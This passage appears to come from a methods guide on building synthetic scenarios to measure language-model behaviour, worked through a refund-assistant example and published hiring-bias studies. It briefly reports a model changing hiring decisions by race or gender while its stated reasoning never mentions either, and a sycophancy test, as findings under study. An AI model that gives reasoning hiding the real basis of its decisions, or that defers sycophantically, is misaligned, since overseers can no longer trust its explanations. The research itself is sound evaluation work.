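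Other recent studies found much less sensitivity. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), paraphrasing a clinical case changed fewer than 9% of the decisions of three leading models. Rerunning an identical case changed 3%, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. Reversing what the patient wanted changed far more decisions, so the models weren't ignoring the text. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports an intermediate result. The size of an effect varied with the wording of a question, but its direction held in all six models tested. Researchers can't assume their own task belongs to either extreme, so they have to measure how sensitive it is to wording.

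Repeating the same prompt won't show whether its wording affects the results. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), two similar prompts for selecting genes each gave very stable results over repeated runs, but the two sets of results differed. There also doesn't seem to be a neutral style that researchers could adopt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 prompts that ask models to score answers and found that no feature of the wording, including length and sentence structure, consistently made the models agree more.

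The remedy is to write several templates, use each in all 18 cells, and report the effect for each template as well as the average. Each template has to ask for the same thing in different words. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) checks whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning, keeps every constraint of the task, is natural English, and really changes the wording. The same four checks suit refund scenarios. How many templates to write is a question of sample size, which comes next.

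### One change that alters two things

A generator can change one slot and still change two things that affect the model's behaviour. Names are the standard example. A researcher who changes a name to signal a different race may also signal a different social class, and will then attribute the effect of both to race.

In a hiring audit, comparing a model's ratings of real applicants could not settle whether it was biased, because applicants of different races or genders might also differ in their qualifications. For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) therefore made several versions of the same applications. They used 801 applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, all of which included both a CV and a video interview, and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four races and two genders, for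 a total of 6,408. They changed names, titles and pronouns, and removed details that might contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. Because the applicant's real university might have been a women's college or a historically Black university, they also gave each version a university drawn at random from three similar ones in Texas, regardless of the assigned race or gender.

The researchers drew each name from a list of 20 for the relevant group. They had selected these names from voter records because the names strongly suggested that group. Using 20 names instead of one means that a peculiarity of a single name can't produce the result. It doesn't rule out the effect of a second association that all 20 share. For example, the names most typical of a group could also suggest a particular social class.

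Gaebler and colleagues then ran a manipulation check, which tests whether the subject noticed what the experimenter changed. They showed the edited applications to the same models and asked for each applicant's race and gender. In most cases, more than 90% of the answers matched the intended identity. Some weaker models gave nonsensical answers or refused, but when they named a race and gender, they nearly always named the intended ones.

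In the main experiment, eight models from 2023 and 2024 rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants generally somewhat higher than white ones. Four rewordings of the instructions, tried on one model, changed these differences only slightly. The models are now too old for us to learn much about current ones from these figures, but the design is still worth copying. However, Gaebler and colleagues point out that a model that ignored names but responded to other signs of race in an application would pass the test, because those signs are the same in all eight versions.

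For a manipulation check on the refund assistant, the researcher would ask it, in a separate conversation, who the customer says approved the refund, how much it is for and whether there is a receipt. Asking in the same conversation could draw the assistant's attention to these factors before it decides. The researcher should also ask about things that should not differ, such as how polite or honest the customer seems. If the assistant describes customers who mention a manager as angrier, the sentence about the manager has changed how angry the customer seems as well as who is said to have approved the refund. A successful check shows only that the model can extract the information when asked. It may still have ignored the information when deciding.

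Chandramouli and Gernand removed one confound from their study, but two remain. In the original scenarios, a disease outbreak and a threatened reserve fund always appeared as possible gains, and a storm and a wildfire always as possible losses, so a difference between gains and losses might have come from the topics. They wrote a mirrored version of each scenario with the same facts and the opposite wording, and all six models still showed a large effect. They also tested whether the effect shrinks when a model can read more about the options on short information cards. But the models without cards answered in a single step, while those with cards first chose which cards to read, and most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble. The effect was smaller when a model could read two cards, but this might be partly because of the extra step or the slant of the cards. Chandramouli and Gernand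 acknowledge this and suggest a further test with balanced cards. They could control for the extra step by giving the models without cards a similar step before their choice.

### Shortcuts and remembered experiments

Scenario generators tend to reuse details, and a reused detail can reveal the answer. In *TRACTA*, Romei de Socio, Pozzato and Merlo (2026) generated 200 logs of disruptions to ports, railways and other services, and the task was to predict which logs added up to a wider breakdown. Places and targets kept the same identifiers from one log to the next. A very simple classifier could exploit this and scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. When the researchers replaced the identifiers with aliases that were new in each log, a comparable classifier scored 0.56. But the score rose to 0.73 when they summarised how often each alias recurred within a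 log, so the pattern of recurrence still provided a shortcut.

The systems in that study were small networks trained on the logs. A language model that sees one refund chat at a time can't learn that order numbers starting with 7 tend to appear alongside managers, though it can if several chats share a conversation or if someone later trains it on them. A single chat can still be flawed if the generator is careless. For example, if the code that inserts the manager's sentence also deletes the customer's greeting, the assistant may respond to the customer's apparent rudeness rather than to the manager's sentence.

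In the matched design, the researcher can check for this by deleting the sentence about the phone call from the versions with the same amount and receipt, then using a program to confirm that the remaining text matches character for character. Messages written by another model will never match exactly, so the researcher can instead remove every mention of approval and train a simple classifier to predict which version each message came from. If the classifier does better than chance, the versions differ in some other way. Generated text may also look so artificial that the assistant recognises it as a test, which needs separate checks.

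A scenario can also resemble an experiment in the model's training data. Hagendorff and colleagues criticise studies that give models well-known psychological tests in their original wording, because a model may just reproduce the published answers. They recommend new wording, characters and actions, and note that procedurally generated tests are less prone to this problem.

A model may still recognise a scenario if the underlying story is famous. Chandramouli and Gernand's outbreak scenario, with its 600 people at risk, closely resembles one Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. For two of the models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, the outbreak accounted for nearly all of the effect that remained once they could read the cards. When the wording said that 400 people would die, GPT-4.1 chose the sure outcome in 73% of runs and GPT-4o in 66%, compared with at least 96.7% in every other scenario.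 The models may have remembered the original scenario or been affected by the mention of deaths, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) offer some evidence that descriptions of human behaviour can influence a model's own choices. They gave GPT-4o and a Qwen model the abstracts of papers on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The more loss aversion a paper reported, the more the models showed when choosing between bets, even though the papers described it as a bias. But the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so some of this effect may have come from following that instruction. The abstracts were also in the prompt, which is not the same as training a model on them.

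A researcher who suspects that a model remembers an experiment can keep its structure and change the story. For example, the refund could become a request to waive a library fine, with a head librarian in place of the manager. If the effect appears only in the familiar version, memory is a plausible explanation, although the researcher should first check that the new story doesn't differ in some other important way.

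### Missing replies and scoring errors

Randomisation can't protect a comparison if the researcher later discards some of the results. An assistant sometimes refuses to handle a case or gives an answer that fits none of the permitted actions, and a researcher may delete such runs as failures. Suppose the assistant pays in 20 of 100 chats where the customer claims a manager's approval and in 20 of 100 where the customer doesn't, so the claim has no effect on payments. Suppose the claim also causes it to refuse to handle 40 of the first 100 chats, while it refuses none of the others. Deleting those 40 chats raises the payment rate with the claim to 20 out of 60, or 33%, and so creates a 13-point difference between the groups.

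To detect this, the researcher should count unusable replies separately in each cell. The safest remedy is to keep every run in the denominator, which is easy here because a chat without a refund in the payment log scores 0. When the outcome is a choice between two answers, a missing answer may have no natural score. In one of their studies, Yechiam and Tarabeih found that GPT-4o chose neither option in 3.5% of cases. They scored these cases halfway between the two options, then repeated the analysis without them and reached the same conclusions. Chandramouli and Gernand dropped one of 11,520 runs and explained why.

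The instructions affect how many replies are usable. In *R.U.Psycho?*, Schelb, Borin and colleagues (2025) gave models a questionnaire. With plainly worded instructions, about 2% of replies matched none of the permitted answers. Asking for a fixed data format reduced this to 1.2%. Such a small gain may not justify using a fixed format for a refund assistant, because it makes the chat look less like real use.

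The last source of error is the scorer, which is the program, model or person that classifies each reply. A payment log is hard to misread, but it is easier to misjudge whether a reply refuses the refund or asks for proof. Newer scoring methods are not necessarily better. Schelb and colleagues labelled 484 replies by hand and compared two automatic scorers with those labels. A simple rule that counted matching words did substantially better than a language model trained for the task. Model scorers are also sensitive to how their instructions are worded. The *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used a Gemini model to label work tasks as exposed to automation or not. When the instructions were reworded, the model's labels matched its earlier ones between 84% and 89% of the time.

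Suppose that a scorer recognises a share *s* of the replies that really ask for proof and wrongly includes a share *f* of the others. If the true rate is *p*, the measured rate is *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*). When *s* and *f* are the same in both versions of the chat, the measured effect is therefore

(*s* − *f*) × (true effect)

With *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05, a true effect of 25 points is measured as about 21. Error rates that are the same in both conditions shrink the measured effect but don't create one. Unequal error rates are more dangerous because they can create a false effect. If the assistant never asks for proof, but the scorer wrongly records a request for proof in 5% of ordinary chats and 15% of chats that mention a manager, the researcher will find a 10-point effect where none exists.

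The scorer should see the assistant's reply without the customer's message, so that the claim can't directly affect the score. The reply may still reveal the claim, for example by repeating the word "manager". The researcher should also label a random sample of replies from every cell by hand, without knowing which cell they came from. The scorer's error rates should then be compared between versions, because a scorer that is right 95% of the time overall may still make most of its mistakes in the cells that matter.

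## Choose how many templates, variants and repeats to run

The generator can turn one refund template into 4,000 chats in a few seconds by changing the product, the price and the order number. The researcher may learn little more from them than from a few dozen. In the template shown earlier, the customer admits that the headphones "work fine". If that admission makes the assistant less likely to accept the claim of a manager's approval, it does so in all 4,000 chats. The researcher then measures the claim's effect precisely for customers who make that admission but poorly for anybody else.

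### Items are a sample too

Psychologists who study language had the same problem with words. Suppose a researcher shows 20 nouns and 20 verbs to 50 people and finds that they read the nouns faster. If the researcher estimates uncertainty only from the differences between people, the result should hold for another 50 people reading the same 40 words, but it might vanish with 40 other words, because the chosen nouns may have been easy ones. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark called this mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" and argued that a finding about language must generalise over items as well as people.

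In statistics, a factor is fixed if the researcher cares about the specific values in the study, and random if those values represent a larger set. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) argue that sentences must nearly always be treated as random, because nobody could list every possible sentence. In the refund study, claimed approval is fixed because the researcher wants to know about managers and colleagues specifically. The researcher has no special interest in the particular templates used, so they are random.

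Brunswik's representative design requires more than a better analysis, which is enough to meet Clark's objection. The researcher also has to draw the situations from a different source.

### The standard error over templates

Suppose the researcher writes *J* templates, estimates the effect of the manager's approval in each, and averages the estimates. The true effect might be 35 percentage points in one template and 15 in another. Let τ be the standard deviation of these true effects between templates (the earlier τ(*x*) was the effect itself). Let σ² be the sampling variance of the effect estimated in one template, which comes from running that template only so many times. The standard error, or typical chance error, of the average is

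SE = √(τ²/*J* + σ²/*J*)

Take 4,000 trials, half with the claim and half without, and payment rates near 50%. Each trial then has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so with *n* trials of each version per template, σ² = 0.25/*n* + 0.25/*n* = 0.5/*n*. If τ is 0.10, the ways of dividing up the 4,000 trials compare as follows:

| Templates | Trials of each version per template | σ² | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
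| 1 | 2,000 | 0.00025 | 0.101 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.027 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.017 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.016 |

The σ² term is the same in every row because it depends only on the total number of trials, so the rows differ only in τ²/*J*. A researcher who treats the 4,000 trials as independent leaves out τ² and reports a standard error of 0.016 whichever row describes the study. With 20 templates and an estimated effect of 4 points, that researcher would report a 95% interval of about 1 to 7 points and conclude that there is an effect. The correct interval is about −1 to 9 points.

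Using 200 templates gives most of the benefit, but the number needed depends heavily on τ. If τ were 0.02, 20 templates would be enough to reduce the standard error to 0.016. The researcher can estimate τ from a pilot, because the variance of the templates' estimated effects is on average τ² + σ². If 20 templates with 100 trials of each version give estimates with a variance of 0.015, subtracting σ² = 0.005 leaves τ² = 0.01.

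The formula also gives the size of the main study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 5 points at the usual 5% significance level, the study needs a standard error of about 1.8 points, which takes roughly 145 templates with 4,000 trials. With 20 templates, no number of trials is enough, because the τ²/*J* term alone keeps the standard error above 2.2 points.

### Repeats, fillings, templates and models

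The researcher can add trials in four ways, and each supports a different generalisation.

| What the researcher adds | What averages out | What the result then covers |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats of the same text | The model's own randomness | That exact text |
| New slot fillings | Peculiarities of products, prices and order numbers | Other fillings of the same template |
| New templates | Peculiarities of wording and layout | Other templates from the same source |
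| New models | Peculiarities of one model | Other models like those tested |

Repeats are the easiest to add but often provide the least information. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times under each of two prompts. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five, so the later runs mostly gave the same result as the first. For the median model, even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval for performance on new problems by only 14%. The models ran at a fairly low randomness setting, and repeats would help more at a higher one.

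Lowering the sampling temperature to reduce the number of repeats is a bad idea. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows why with a short example. Suppose a model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its most likely answer, so a chance of 0.6 becomes 1 and a chance of 0.4 becomes 0. This triples the variance between questions, and repeats cannot reduce that variance. Lowering the temperature also means the researcher is studying a different behavioural policy from the one the shop will use.

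Repeats are necessary when the question is about individual prompts. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that with one run per prompt, a researcher can't separate the effect of a prompt from the model's randomness. One run of each filled-in template is enough when the question is about an average over many templates.

New templates take longer to write than new fillings take to generate, so the best design depends on the resources each requires. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of repeats when new problems take more resources than new runs. For the refund study, with τ = 0.10 and rates near 50%, the same calculation gives 5√*c* trials of each version per template, where *c* is the number of runs that would use the same resources as one template. The design with 200 templates and 10 trials is therefore the best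 split if writing and checking a template takes the same resources as four runs. If it takes the same resources as 100 runs, the best split is fewer templates with 50 trials of each version.

A study of 4,000 refund chats with one assistant has a sample of only one assistant, however many templates, variants and repeats it uses. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns against treating repeated replies from one model as if they came from separate participants, because they all share the same training and internal settings.

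The earlier calculation for 520 chats without a payment assumed, as Kaur does, that the trials were independent. If the 520 chats were made by filling in five templates, they are not independent, and they are much weaker evidence that the assistant rarely pays.

### Clustered errors and mixed models

The simplest correct analysis is to calculate one effect per template and treat those *J* effects as the data. The standard error is their standard deviation divided by √*J*, so you don't need to estimate τ separately. In the pilot above, the standard error is √(0.015/20), or 0.027.

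Clustered standard errors extend this to less tidy designs. A cluster is a group of trials that share something, here a template. The calculation adds a term to the ordinary standard error for how far trials in the same cluster depart from the average in the same direction. If trials in a cluster always give the same result, the cluster counts as one observation, and if their results are unrelated, the added term disappears. On one reading-comprehension test, where several questions concern the same passage, Miller found that the clustered error was about three times the ordinary one, but on another it was only 10% larger.

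A mixed model is a regression that estimates the average effect and the variation between templates together. A random intercept lets templates differ in how often the assistant pays, and a random slope lets them differ in how much the claim changes that. The refund researcher needs the random slope, because a model with only random intercepts treats the effect as the same in every template, which leaves out τ² and makes the error too small. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises considering random slopes when the condition varies within items, and always reporting the number of clusters.

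A badly specified mixed model can also make the standard error too large. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on the same 1,497 questions and at first allowed for differences between school subjects but not between individual questions. Allowing for differences between questions too cut the standard error of a comparison from 0.0157 to 0.0130, because some questions are hard for every model and that shared difficulty cancels out when the models are compared.

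### Published results under corrected errors

The best-documented case is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which turned 100 school mathematics questions into templates and generated 50 new versions of each by changing names and numbers. Most of the 25 models tested scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, and the paper concluded that the models were not really reasoning. The 5,000 new questions still came from only 100 templates.

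Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the models. They estimated the uncertainty by resampling the 100 templates with replacement 2,000 times. The difference was statistically significant in only 8 of the 20 models. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. After they adjusted for this, the difference was no longer significant in four of the eight.

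The other 12 models may also have been affected, since a real drop can be too small for 100 templates to reveal. An earlier reanalysis, ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, found a significant difference in only 4 of the 25 models, one of which had improved. But it had only total scores, so it couldn't match each original question with its variants. To test for a general decline, it used one model from each of seven families, because related models are not independent evidence. The decline was just significant with the largest model from each family (*p* = 0.047) and not quite significant with the smallest (*p* = 0.078). That looks like weak evidence for a modest general decline. By contrast, when Mirzadeh and colleagues inserted an irrelevant clause into the questions, every model did significantly worse, and the reanalysis confirmed this.

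Rankings of models can also be unreliable. With correct intervals, Zhou and colleagues could not distinguish the models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their table. Mandujano Reyes found significant differences in 5 of 15 pairs of models, but only 3 remained significant after correction for the 15 comparisons. The refund researcher also risks false positives by testing the claim separately in all six combinations of amount and receipt. If there were no effect in any of them, six independent tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one significant result 26% of the time.

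The model that scores the replies can be a larger source of error than the template. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications. In one of them, a safety test, the choice of scoring model accounted for 44% of the variance and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. A study that reads its outcome from a payment log avoids this problem because it needs no scoring model, but a study that uses a model to score the assistant's politeness does not.

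Correcting for dependence between replies to the same prompt sometimes changes little. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) first analysed 837 replies about individualist and collectivist values as if they were independent. Differences between prompts accounted for about a quarter of the variation, but the main result remained highly significant in a mixed model that allowed for them. A large effect that is similar across prompts will usually remain significant after this correction.

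### Why one author's templates do not sample real use

These calculations treat the templates as random draws from a larger set. Miller calls that set hypothetical and unseen. Zhou and colleagues concede that they took the most recent problems on a website, which is not a random draw from a defined population. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three prompt styles as a sample of all the strategies in common use, but three would be a very small sample even if they had been drawn at random.

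Two hundred refund templates written by one person are a sample of the templates that person would write. The customers in them might always explain themselves in order and never threaten to call their bank, and another 2,000 templates by the same person would have the same gap. Using a language model to write them replaces the person's habits with the model's. Recruiting several writers adds variety, but the templates still aren't a sample of what the shop's customers write.

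If the effect averages 25 points over everything this author would write but 9 points over the shop's real chats, the estimate is off by 16 points before any chance error. Going from 20 templates to 200 reduces the typical total error only from 16.2 points to 16.1. The confidence interval shrinks by more than a third, but it is still centred near 25 points instead of 9. Kaur therefore lists representative inputs and a large enough sample as separate requirements.

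To follow Brunswik's advice, the refund researcher could pick 200 disputed refunds at random from the shop's records and base one template on each, keeping the customer's phrasing and the order in which the complaint unfolds. The number of templates would not change, but the standard error would now describe uncertainty about results for chats close to the shop's own.

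## Add realistic detail one part at a time

Templates based on the shop's records differ from the researcher's own in many ways. If a manager's approval raises payments much less in the templates from the records, the cause could be the length of the real chats, the customers' tone or a detail in the order history. To find out which, the researcher can start from the bare scenario and add realistic material in stages.

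The researcher starts with the bare scenario, which consists of the order record and the customer's message, and adds one detail from the work the assistant will do at the shop. This could be a longer document (the customer's full order history), the organisation's own text (the shop's returns handbook), a real constraint (a monthly limit on refunds) or an open-ended reply (the assistant writes freely instead of choosing from four actions). The researcher then runs the new scenario with and without the claim of approval and tests whether the claim's effect differs from its effect in the bare scenario.

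The claim has to keep the same wording and the same place in the customer's message. Even then, a sentence that made up a fifth of a short prompt may be hard to find in ten pages, so the researcher should repeat the manipulation check after each addition. If the assistant can't report who approved the refund, the effect may have shrunk only because the assistant missed the claim. Every addition also lengthens the prompt. To separate the effect of length from that of content, the researcher can add unrelated text of the same length, such as the shop's guide to delivery times.

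### Effects that depend on context

Invented results for the refund assistant might look like this:

| Scenario | No approval claimed | Manager | Effect of the claim | Change from bare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 5% | 30% | 25 points | |
| With order history | 6% | 30% | 24 points | −1 |
| With delivery guide (control) | 5% | 28% | 23 points | −2 |
| With returns handbook | 2% | 8% | 6 points | −19 |
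| With monthly limit | 3% | 20% | 17 points | −8 |
| With open-ended reply | 4% | 22% | 18 points | −7 |
| All except the delivery guide | 1% | 4% | 3 points | −22 |

When a factor's effect depends on the context, statisticians say that the factor and the context interact. If Δ(*c*) is the effect of the claim in context *c*, the interaction is

Δ(*c*) − Δ(bare)

For the handbook this is (8 − 2) − (30 − 5) = −19 points. The delivery guide changes the effect very little, so the handbook's length can't be the main reason. Perhaps the handbook explains that managers record their approvals on the order.

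Adding each of the four realistic ingredients separately changes the effect by −1, −19, −8 and −7 points. If these changes were additive, the effect with all four would be −10 points, but it is 3 in the table, so the researcher also has to run the full version. Testing every combination of four ingredients takes 16 contexts. A smaller design uses ten: the bare scenario, each ingredient alone, the full version, and the full version with each ingredient removed in turn.

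In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) found a large interaction between a job candidate's stated race (the factor) and the wording of the job advertisement (the context). They asked six small, openly available models to rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly they would recommend the job to the candidate. Each of 20 pairs of advertisements shared a job title, but one version welcomed candidates from under-represented backgrounds and the other asked for qualities such as "seamless cultural fit".

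| Advertisement | White candidate | Black candidate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive wording | 7.16 | 8.45 | 1.29 |
| "Cultural fit" wording | 6.16 | 6.25 | 0.09 |

The average difference of 0.69 is not accurate for either kind of advertisement. Under the second wording, Black and white candidates scored almost the same on average. Kitahara and Yamaguchi say this wording penalises non-white candidates because their scores fell further than those of white candidates. Averaging also hides differences between models. Mistral, one of the six, rated non-white candidates 1.27 points below white ones under the second wording. The candidates were described only by their race and an interest in new jobs, and Kitahara and Yamaguchi acknowledge that this lack of background probably exaggerates the effects.

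They also tested the parts of a scenario separately in an experiment on gender. Women scored 0.82 points lower for jobs advertised in competitive language than for jobs advertised in cooperative language. The job titles also differed ("Senior Sales Strategist" versus "Patient Care Coordinator"), which might have caused the gap. But the gap was still 0.69 points when the titles were hidden, and there was no significant gap when only the titles were shown.

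For men, the competitive language lowered scores by 0.26 points, which was not significant. Concluding that the language affects women and men differently requires a test of the difference between the two gaps, here 0.56 points. Kitahara and Yamaguchi report only the separate tests, and a significant result for women alongside a non-significant one for men does not establish that difference. Similarly, a refund researcher who finds a significant effect in the bare scenario and no significant effect with the order history added cannot conclude from those two results alone that realism removed the effect.

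Interactions also take more data to measure. With payment rates near 50%, and ignoring variation between templates, 4,000 chats give a standard error of 1.6 points for one effect. If the researcher splits the same chats between two contexts, the standard error of the change in the effect is 3.2 points, and reducing it to 1.6 takes 16,000 chats. Using the same templates in both contexts helps, because a template that raises the effect equally in both doesn't affect the difference between them.

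### Hiring decisions with a real company's text

The best-known experiment showing that realistic detail can overturn a simple result also comes from hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started from earlier studies in which a short instruction not to discriminate had nearly eliminated bias. They tested four commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four openly available ones (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3). Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the method will stay useful longer than the percentages.

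In the simple setting, the prompt told the model to answer yes or no to whether each candidate should get an interview. The researchers changed only the signs of race or gender, such as the name, and compared the interview rates. They tried four anti-bias instructions: a brief reminder that discrimination is illegal, a stronger warning against either penalising or favouring disadvantaged groups, an instruction to look for hidden assumptions in the model's assessment, and a long statement about judging everyone on merit. Averaged over the four instructions, the open models' interview rates differed between groups by about 2 percentage points or less.

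To make the setting realistic, Karvonen and Marks kept the anti-bias instructions and added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture copied from its careers page. With text from Meta, Mistral's gap between Black and white candidates rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. The commercial models they tested developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Gaps reached 12 points across the settings, and 15 for some combinations of model, context and instruction. Every gap favoured Black candidates over white ones or women over men.

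The additions also interacted. When the commercial models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, the gap with Meta's text disappeared. When the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the gap returned. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everybody under this stricter instruction, so Karvonen and Marks replaced it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in that condition. For Claude, the comparison therefore mixes the effect of the instruction with the difference between the two models.

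In one realistic setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, but its reasoning never mentioned either. Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed this bias, and only comparing the versions did. This is a good reason to keep the controlled factor when making a scenario more realistic.

Karvonen and Marks added the company's name, location and culture text together, so their main comparison can't show which of them mattered. Meta's page included phrases about people from all backgrounds, which might have encouraged the models to favour minority candidates. When Karvonen and Marks deleted those phrases and retested three commercial models, the gaps were similar in size.

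The realistic prompts also made the models much more selective. The open models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates in the simple setting and 40% to 83% in the realistic one. Bias can be harder to detect when most candidates are accepted, so some of it may already have been present in the simple setting. Mistral's acceptance rate fell from 87% to 40%. If a candidate's race multiplied the odds of acceptance by the same amount in both settings, a 2-point gap at 87% would become about 4 points at 40%. The observed gap was 11 points, so selectivity alone probably doesn't account for the result. This is a rough check, because it treats all the résumés as equally likely to succeed.

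The uncertainty may also be larger than reported. The error bars treat the runs under the four anti-bias instructions as independent, although all four used the same résumés. In the worst case the correct error bars would be twice as wide.

A researcher studying refunds can avoid the problem of selectivity by choosing cases so that the assistant grants refunds about equally often in the bare and realistic scenarios. For example, if the handbook makes the assistant stricter, the researcher can pair the handbook with disputes over smaller sums. But this changes the cases as well as the context, so the researcher should also report the results for the original cases.

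### What carried over from the simple setting

The simple tests gave a misleading estimate of how biased the models would be, but simple synthetic data still helped Karvonen and Marks reduce the bias. They gave the open models short artificial scenarios, which another language model had written for an earlier study, and recorded the activations, the lists of numbers a model computes as it reads a prompt. They averaged the activations separately for scenarios about Black people and scenarios about white people. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction *u* in activation space along which the model seems to represent race. They found a direction for gender in the same way.

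They then removed the differences along these directions while the model was reading real résumés. If *v* is an activation and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups along *u*, the edited activation is

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

*v*·*u* measures how far the activation *v* lies along the direction *u*. The edit moves every activation to the midpoint along *u*, whichever group the candidate belongs to, and leaves everything perpendicular to *u* unchanged. The researchers applied it at every layer of the model and to every piece of text.

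In the realistic settings, this usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the résumé suggested race through a college instead of a name, by mentioning an alumni network at Howard University or Morehouse College (both historically Black) or at Georgetown or Emory. The artificial scenarios had signalled race in other ways, so the models seem to use a similar internal representation in both cases.

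A mechanism can therefore carry over to realistic use even when a rate of behaviour doesn't, though this isn't guaranteed. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt on two smaller models that roughly halved the bias and generalised poorly from one prompt template to another. Their own edit had side effects on the smaller Gemma-3 model. It raised the share of candidates the model accepted in the realistic setting from 54% to 67% and lowered its score on a general knowledge test by 3.7 points. They also tried to use models' internal features to predict which models would become biased in realistic settings, but the results were inconclusive.

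For the refund assistant, an equivalent result would be a reason for the payments that leads to a successful fix. Suppose generated chats suggest that the assistant accepts customers' claims because it can't look up approvals. The researcher can predict that giving it a list of approvals will reduce payments on false claims, and test this in more realistic chats. The researcher can't conclude from the generated chats that the assistant pays 30% of such customers at the shop.

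The direction of a bias sometimes carries over from simple prompts to realistic ones as well. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) used a very simple prompt with 120 real résumés and older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé. Karvonen and Marks found gaps in the same direction with realistic prompts, as did Gaebler and colleagues for teaching jobs. Results for race are less consistent. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an audit of more than 360,000 résumés in which leading models gave lower scores to Black men but favoured Black women.

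Anti-bias instructions don't always work in simple settings, either. Gerszberg and colleagues added a statement about diversity and fairness to their bare prompts, and it did not reliably reduce the differences between men and women. So the near-zero gaps in Karvonen and Marks's simple setting may depend on the models and the exact instructions.

### Open-ended replies

An open-ended reply differs from other realistic details because it changes the measure as well as the situation. In the study by Gerszberg and colleagues, the models hired women more often, but most of them also offered women less pay. Asking only about hiring would therefore have shown a bias in the opposite direction from asking only about salaries. The models also hired 15% to 40% fewer candidates, depending on the prompt, when they had to give a reason for their decision.

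Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, tested whether short answers can stand in for long ones. They began with a standard measure of gender bias, which gives a model a phrase such as "accountant is" and compares the probabilities that the next word is male or female. They used 20 occupations with mostly female workers and 20 with mostly male workers, and calculated three metrics. Roughly, neutrality measures how far the model departs from an even split, skew measures whether it favours one gender overall, and stereotype measures whether it follows the usual association between gender and occupation.

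Lum and colleagues then designed three writing tasks that people might actually give a model: a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a given occupation, a persona (a short sketch of an imaginary user that designers use when planning a product), and a simple paragraph for someone learning English. They calculated matching versions of the three metrics from the gender of the people in these texts, for nine models including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral.

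The standard metrics did not correlate significantly with those from the writing tasks. To find the model whose writing was least biased, choosing by the standard metrics was no better than choosing at random. Results on one writing task also largely failed to predict results on another, so a test with bedtime stories couldn't replace a test with personas.

Nine models are too few to show that the measures are unrelated. With nine, an ordinary correlation has to be stronger than about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.5, which would make the short test moderately useful, a study of this size would fail to detect it about three times in four. Lum and colleagues conclude only that there is not yet evidence to justify using the standard metrics as proxies for bias in real use, and their results support this. They also say that they did not validate their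 writing tasks for realism, and that a teacher choosing a model should test it on the exercises the teacher needs.

Going from "accountant is" to a bedtime story changes the request, the length of the answer and the method of scoring at once. A follow-up study could ask for one sentence about an accountant, then a paragraph, then a story, and score all three by the gender of the main character. Length would be a likely cause if the ranking of models changed between the sentence and the paragraph, and genre would be a likely cause if the ranking changed only with the story.

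Asking a model to describe itself is an even less direct measure. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models questionnaires about personality and self-control, then tested their behaviour. In a card game that measures risk-taking, for example, a model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some carried penalties. In a test of sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma and then saw the same dilemma with a user's contrary opinion.

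Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction that research on people would predict, where chance would give 50%. The largest Qwen model was an exception, with 82% of its links in the expected direction. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, 64% and 68%, were not clearly different from chance.

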